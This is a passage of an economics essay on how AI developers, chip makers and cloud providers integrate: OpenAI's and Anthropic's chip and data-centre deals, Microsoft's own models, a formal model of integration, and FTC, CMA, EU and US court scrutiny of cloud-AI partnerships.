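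Google integrated from the start, and its TPUs still became more general. This is some evidence against Harada's theoretical argument that a firm which integrates too early may never develop know-how that other industries can use. Renting the chips to outsiders probably helped make them more general, because it gave Google a reason to make them easier to program.

### Designing, leasing and owning

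OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding from models towards chips and data centres. A developer can design a chip, lease equipment or own it, and the risks differ. News reports often describe all of these as developers building their own computing.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a plan with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators, which OpenAI designs and Broadcom develops, between late 2026 and the end of 2029. If the chip is late or slow, OpenAI loses the money it spent on the design and has to find other capacity quickly. The finished chips would also be about the most specific asset in AI computing, since at first only OpenAI's software would run on them. Their *s* would be close to zero unless OpenAI found other users, as Google eventually did for its own chips.

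Anthropic has also taken early steps towards designing chips. 新智元 reports that it set up a custom silicon unit in August 2026 and hired Salek, two months after hiring Clive Chan, an early member of OpenAI's chip team. These hires suggest that a company can pay for a chip design and still lose the designers.

OpenAI rents capacity from Oracle at the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe built the data centre, and Oracle leased it and filled it with Nvidia chips. This arrangement made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, mostly by giving it another supplier.

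Anthropic owns very little. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, against revenue of $16.3 billion, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Leasing does not remove the risk that better chips will make the equipment obsolete. A tenant that has signed for five years has to keep paying even if a much better chip appears after two, so the owner's main risk is that the chips will be worth little when the lease ends, or earlier if the tenant defaults.

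### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic leases chips through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct and places them in data centres that partners run for it. The first of these data centres opened in 2026. Forlini reports that the programme is meant to make Anthropic less dependent on competitors. Anthropic warns that the cloud companies could "gain insight" into its business and use this against it.

The company commits to buildings early and to most of the chips later. Because its models run on four kinds of chip, it can choose among suppliers when a building is nearly ready. This gives it more bargaining power than if it had designed the site around one supplier's chips.

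Anthropic's largest lease, however, is already for one kind of chip, the TPU. The rent is $125.2 billion over five years, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The Broadcom notes can cover about a third of this. Broadcom adds the notes' 9% annual interest to the debt every quarter, so each $100 of rent paid this way becomes a debt of about $156 after five years. Rijo found that notes issued during a period of breach carry 13% interest, which would raise that debt to about $190.

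Anthropic would have the least protection when it was already in trouble. KSL reports that certain defaults could make much of the remaining rent due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic has put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

Lenders have also had to decide who bears the loss if the chips end up worth little. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. The banks are arranging the senior loans, which the new company repays first, and Blackstone committed to the junior ones. Broadcom supports the equipment's residual value, roughly what it will sell for after Anthropic has used it, up to the amount of the senior loans (Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone,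 Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026)).

This makes sense because Broadcom knows the chips better than a bank does and could more easily find them another user. It also suggests that lenders are less sure of the chips' resale value than the growing list of TPU customers might imply. Broadcom is now exposed to Anthropic as its supplier, lender and the guarantor of its equipment.

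The power contracts last much longer. Some run for 20 years, which would outlast several generations of chips, and require Anthropic to make minimum payments and cover fuel costs without a cap. Global Data Center Hub argues that a gas plant built for Anthropic would have no other source of income if Anthropic stopped paying. This slightly overstates the risk, since another AI company might take over the site, though one would be hard to find in a slump.

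Anthropic Direct makes Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies and more dependent on Broadcom. 22V Research (2026) estimates that Broadcom's custom chips will make up over 70% of Anthropic's computing fleet by the end of the decade. Google also helps design the TPU, so Anthropic will still rely on Google's technology even in data centres that Google does not run.

### Microsoft builds its own models

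Microsoft has moved from cloud computing into models. At its developer conference in June 2026, it introduced seven models under the name MAI. According to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), it now uses them for some features where they are cheaper or where customers care where their data is stored, but OpenAI and Anthropic still handle most of the traffic in Copilot.

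*微软CEO深度访谈* (卜) reproduces an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company wanted models it controlled from end to end. It also used OpenAI's technology to improve them late in training. Microsoft's licence to that technology is therefore helping it prepare for a time when it may no longer have one. Even if Microsoft's own MAI models do not match OpenAI's best, as long as they can do a good part of the work, OpenAI cannot ask for much more at renewal than the extra value its technology provides.

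Microsoft also has to share out scarce chips, which Nadella said it divides among cloud customers, its own applications and internal research. He said the company had turned down easy money from renting raw GPU capacity to new AI labs. In July Microsoft executives told Business Insider that Copilot gets capacity before Azure customers do, even as the company raised its cloud sales quotas by 30% (Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). OpenAI and Anthropic have large contracts with Microsoft, so the policy probably matters most to customers without guaranteed capacity.

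One of Nadella's reasons was that AI labs will eventually build their own infrastructure, which makes them unreliable as a cloud company's main customers. This prediction could be partly self-fulfilling, because cloud companies that expect the labs to leave may favour other customers, which gives the labs more reason to go.

### A model of integration

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) shows when a merger between an AI developer and a customer is beneficial. In the paper's model, the customer builds an application on the developer's AI model for two periods. A rival developer appears in the second period, and the customer can switch to it.

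The deployer earns θ for each unit of use and pays the developer a fee *w*. The deployer also chooses how much effort *Q* to put into adapting the AI model, at a cost of *cQ*²/(1 + η) in the first period, where *c* sets how expensive adaptation is and η measures openness, or how much the developer reveals that helps with adaptation. More effort leads to more use. The deployer also learns from use, which makes the same developer's model cheaper to adapt in the second period. The strength of this learning is *k*. Openness also makes the rival's model easier to adapt.

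A separate deployer chooses first-period effort of

*Q* = (1 + η)(θ − *w*)/2*c*.

If the two firms merge, the fee disappears and effort rises to (1 + η)θ/2*c*. But Xu and colleagues assume that the merged firm must use its own model in both periods, so it gives up the chance to switch.

The trade-off can be large in the paper's illustrative example, which sets θ = 5, *c* = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and maximum openness of 1.5. When learning is weak, the separate developer charges the high fee, reveals everything and lets the deployer switch to the rival in the second period. The deployer's effort is 3.1 in the first period and rises to 14.1 in the second, when it pays the rival's low fee. The merged firm's effort is 6.3 in the first period. In the second, it stays at 6.3 if there is no learning and rises to 10.2 if *k* = 0.1.

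With these numbers, the merger raises the two firms' joint profit once *k* passes about 0.12, but users gain only once it passes about 0.17. Between those values, the firms would want to merge even though their users would be worse off. The figures depend on the inputs, but Xu and colleagues prove more generally that integration is beneficial when learning is strong and can be harmful when it is weak. They also find that the harm shrinks if the merged firm is allowed to use the rival's model for some of its work, as Microsoft does in Copilot.

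The trade-off applies fairly well to chips. An AI developer that tunes its software to TPUs resembles the deployer, the margin on the chips resembles the fee, and the engineers' experience with one kind of chip resembles *k*. Portable software like Anthropic's would make *k* smaller, because more of that experience would be useful on other chips. By this reasoning, Anthropic has less to gain than DeepMind from belonging to a chip company.

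Other parts of the model fit AI partnerships badly. It has no limit on capacity, although scarce chips cause much of the conflict inside Google and Microsoft. It also leaves out the supplier's sunk investment in data centres. Most importantly, it contains no hold-up in the usual sense, since the developer sets each period's fee before the deployer chooses its effort and cannot raise it afterwards. The benefit of merging comes from removing a fee that discouraged effort and from the learning that follows. The model therefore helps explain why firms might integrate even if nobody expects to be held up.

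### Other reasons to integrate

AI companies probably design their own chips mainly because Nvidia's profit margins are so high. Nvidia's gross margin was above 70% in its 2025 and 2026 financial years, meaning that every $100 of sales cost it less than $30 in production. A developer with its own design can hope to keep part of the difference after paying its engineers and a partner such as Broadcom. High prices are not hold-up if the customer knows them before committing to anything. Companies are also working hardest to replace Nvidia's chips, which are the least specific and the easiest to rent from someone else. If hold-up were their main concern, they would be keenest to replace the most specific chips.

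The same reasoning applies less strongly to buildings. 22V Research puts recent deals for capacity with Nvidia's newest chips at about $16 million per megawatt a year, and a building with power but no chips at about $2 million. Most of the $14 million difference pays for the chips and for running them rather than for the cloud company's profit, but a large developer could save a lot by capturing even a small part of the difference.

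Only companies that need a great many chips can justify designing their own. A design that cost $1 billion and saved $5,000 a chip would pay for itself after 200,000 chips, which is easy for a company planning several gigawatts of capacity but out of reach for a small lab. A developer that controls the design can also fit the chip to what it knows its next models will need, an advantage Google has had for a decade.

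The need to secure computing capacity quickly explains much of Anthropic Direct. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its capacity and that it has underestimated its needs before. A company in that position would reserve buildings early even if it trusted its suppliers completely.

Hold-up better explains why Anthropic wants to run data centres outside the big clouds and why Microsoft wants its own models. Each was relying on a competitor for something it could not quickly replace, and neither has cut that competitor off. Anthropic increased its commitment to Google in the same month it published its plans for Anthropic Direct, which suggests it wants an alternative to bargain with at least as much as it wants to leave.

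## How competition authorities and economists judged the partnerships

The exclusivity that protected Microsoft's data centres also prevented other cloud companies from winning OpenAI's business, and a cloud company without a customer of that size may find it hard to justify a large cluster. Economists call this foreclosure, which means denying rivals access to customers or inputs they need, or giving them worse access. A supplier that owns part of a developer also has a reason to treat that developer well and its competitors badly.

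Critics and defenders of these partnerships mostly disagree about how much protection the suppliers needed. If Microsoft's clusters would have been nearly worthless without OpenAI, Microsoft might not have built them without exclusivity, and exclusivity did rivals little harm. If other customers would readily have rented the clusters, a shorter or weaker clause would have been enough, and the extra exclusivity only kept competitors out.

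### When poor service pays

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They worried that such a firm would integrate vertically, extending its power into the products built on its model, and wanted competition authorities to keep the market open to challengers. The monopoly has not appeared, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still compete closely. But a cloud company can harm a developer without a monopoly in models if the developer cannot easily switch to another provider.

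Suppose a cloud company has its own AI lab and also rents computing to an independent developer. If it gives the developer slow or unreliable service, the developer loses customers worth 100 in profit. Some of them move to the cloud company's own lab, which gains 30 in profit. But the developer also buys less computing, which costs the cloud company 40 in profit. Poor service therefore leaves the cloud company 10 worse off, so it has a financial reason to serve the developer well.

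The answer changes if the cloud company doesn't lose the 40. During a shortage, it can rent the spare chips to someone else. A developer whose spending is below its minimum payment still has to pay the minimum, unless the poor service is a serious breach. In either case the cloud company gains 30. A minimum payment therefore reduces what the cloud company loses by giving a competitor poor service.

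A 15% stake in the developer would halve the gain, because the cloud company would lose 15 on its shares. The gain would disappear if the developer could move its work to another cloud before its customers noticed. The example leaves out reputation, which matters a lot to a cloud company whose other customers may compete with it too.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents about their partnerships. The FTC used a legal power that lets it study companies without accusing them of anything. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which hides many names and figures to protect business secrets.

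By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of this money came back as cloud purchases, which the staff called circular spending. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested. The minimums it has accepted since are about 27 and 40 times as large.

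According to one cloud company's internal documents, the company thought it was risking little by building for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner defaulted. In terms of the cluster example, it believed that *s* was high. This weakens the argument that suppliers needed exclusivity to protect their investments. However, AI chips were scarce at the time, and a company trying to justify a big investment has a reason to play down the risk.

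The contracts also gave suppliers a say in decisions that developers would normally make alone. At least one supplier received advance notice of important decisions. One contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before releasing it on the partner's cloud. The developer also could not keep a substantially better model for its own service, so it lost one way of winning customers directly.

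The staff worried that cloud companies might withhold computing capacity from developers other than their partners. In 2023 one of the companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity and could not sign long contracts. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce GPUs. These documents show that big customers crowded out small ones, but a shortage could have caused that without any plan to foreclose rivals.

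As evidence of switching costs, the staff cited the time OpenAI took to move its services to Microsoft Azure. OpenAI agreed to the move in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still under way in December 2020, 17 months later. The staff also noted that customers could use Amazon's and Google's chips only through those companies' clouds, so a developer that relied on the chips had to replace them when it changed clouds. Google has since begun to separate its chips from its cloud by selling TPUs for customers' own premises.

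Suppliers also learned a great deal about their partners. One could see weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. According to an FTC staff summary, one cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". The staff mainly worried that suppliers would use such information to compete with their partners, but it would also help them bargain, because a supplier that knows a customer's revenue and future needs can estimate how much it can charge before the customer leaves.

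A partnership can remove a potential competitor in model development or help to create one, depending on how the cloud company uses it. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for their own model development on top of the investment in their partner. Another company saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own models were good enough.

All five commissioners voted to publish the report. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of important inputs. Two Republican commissioners objected to the chapter on possible harm to competition. Ferguson called it speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism" (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Holyoak shared this objection and suggested that future work examine whether contracts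 between these companies restrict free speech (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025).

Ferguson and Holyoak were right that the study could not establish harm. The staff had collected no evidence from rival developers or other customers, and acknowledged that a full analysis of competition was beyond the report's scope. But the objection does not affect the staff's findings about the contracts, which Ferguson considered valuable. He also wanted the FTC to ensure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken a competitive threat.

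Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after writing his statement. In August 2025, *Cloud and Competition Policy*, a review by the law firm Troutman, still described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

### The UK's tests of control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether the partnerships counted as mergers. It can review a deal only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control. The deal must also be big enough, measured by the target's UK turnover or the companies' combined share of supply.

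The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out the three levels of control that UK law recognises. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest is full legal control. Moving from a lower level to a higher one can count as a new merger.

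The CMA ended its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic was too small for the partnership to qualify for review. Silicon Republic's *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe* reports that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and that the deal did not reach the 25% threshold for share of supply. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) therefore did not settle whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

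Amazon did have some unusual rights. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Anthropic had to consult Amazon on significant business issues and notify it first of any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counter-offer. This right to early notice, like Microsoft's right of first refusal, can discourage rival bidders. Anthropic is also much larger now than at the time of the decision. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and if just 1% of that came from the UK, its UK sales for those six months would be well over £70 million.

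Two months later, in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did reach the question of influence and decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. The *Summary of phase 1 decision* shows that the CMA weighed Google's shares and consultation rights together with Anthropic's use of Google for computing and for selling its models. Anthropic has since committed to buy far more computing from Google, so the CMA's reasoning about computing may be out of date.

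### OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft

The Microsoft inquiry was much harder. It began in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him four days later with Microsoft's support. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether that influence had grown into de facto control.

Altman's dismissal provided little evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The board told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing it. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to leave, which put pressure on the board, but most of the staff were already threatening to resign. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced events without driving them.

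The evidence about computing was stronger. OpenAI's needs were growing rapidly while Microsoft was its exclusive supplier. The CMA found that this let Microsoft put "significant pressure" on OpenAI and had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA removed most of the examples from the published decision for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot judge how severe the pressure was.

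OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. In September 2024 it made a new submission on Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, and later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. It also argued that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain more influence.

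That last argument comes close to an accusation of hold-up. OpenAI was already committed to Microsoft and wanted to change its own structure, and Microsoft could ask for something in return for not blocking the change. However, OpenAI was not a neutral witness, because it was renegotiating its computing contract with Microsoft at about the same time and could benefit from a regulator's support.

Microsoft loosened its exclusivity in January 2025, six weeks before the decision. The CMA noted that Microsoft was still the only computing supplier for OpenAI's API, the service other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. But OpenAI now relied less on Microsoft for computing and had also raised money from other investors.

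The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's policy but could not determine it. It gave particular weight to recent changes in the partnership, so it might have decided differently a few months earlier. The inquiry may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen its terms, although OpenAI's growing demand for computing is enough to explain the change.

All three decisions were rulings on jurisdiction. The CMA stopped before assessing the partnerships' effect on competition, so it did not find them harmless. In the Microsoft case it wrote that its conclusion "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

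### Hold-up without control

A supplier can hold up a customer it does not control. In the earlier switching example, the supplier could overcharge the developer without shares, a board seat or a veto, while the developer remained free to choose its own models and customers.

In AI cases, the CMA asks whether a computing or distribution agreement makes a developer so dependent on the supplier that the supplier can influence the developer's policy. This test should detect a supplier that uses its position to stop a developer from working with a competitor, but it is much less likely to detect one that only asks for more money.

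The CMA also examined only how far Microsoft could influence OpenAI. Under merger law, it had no reason to ask what OpenAI could extract from Microsoft once Microsoft had built data centres for it, but hold-up theory treats both risks in the same way.

Timing also makes these partnerships hard to review. A developer's dependence often grows for years after it signs, as it adapts its software and promises to buy more, so an early review may find very little. But the CMA generally has only four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation, counted from the deal or from when the important facts became known. It did not investigate Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By the time OpenAI had become important, the CMA could no longer challenge Microsoft's original acquisition of influence.

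Proving hold-up would not necessarily prove harm to competition, since an overcharge may only move money from the developer to the supplier. Customers suffer if the developer responds by raising prices or training fewer models, or if the supplier uses its position to weaken a competitor. An authority would need evidence of those effects beyond the contract itself.

### Cloud rules and the ChatGPT users' suit

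The CMA's separate inquiry into the UK cloud market did not require a finding that any company controlled an AI developer. In January 2025 it provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had strong positions in the specialised computing used for AI, and that access to AI models was not yet a strong reason for customers to choose a particular cloud. The second finding, which the CMA noted in its Microsoft decision, weakens the worry that Microsoft could win many cloud customers by keeping OpenAI's models from its rivals.

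The inquiry's final report, in July 2025, identified technical barriers and charges for moving data as obstacles to switching cloud providers. It recommended that the CMA prioritise investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to impose rules on their conduct. Rules that make it easier to leave a cloud provider address hold-up more directly than merger law does, because they reduce what the provider can extract from a customer whether or not it owns shares in that customer.

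The European Commission said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply. It continued to ask whether the exclusivity clauses could harm competitors.

In a US lawsuit, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, ChatGPT subscribers claim that Microsoft used its exclusivity clause to restrict OpenAI's computing supply and so kept ChatGPT's prices high. They say that during a price war in February 2025, ChatGPT's prices per token (the small unit of text that AI models process) reached 100 to 200 times those of competitors. Comparing prices per token ignores differences in quality, so the gap does not show how much of the price came from the clause.

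Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration. At a hearing in April, it called the subscribers' alleged injury indirect and speculative, according to Miller's *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (2026). In September 2026, the judge refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports.

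The subscribers' theory is possible, but holding OpenAI back would also have cost Microsoft money, because Microsoft sold computing to OpenAI and shared in its revenue. A real shortage could have had the same effect on ChatGPT, and the FTC staff quote Microsoft telling investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity". The best evidence for the subscribers would be records showing that Microsoft had spare chips when OpenAI was asking for more. On a motion to dismiss, a court tests the complaint before it weighs such evidence.
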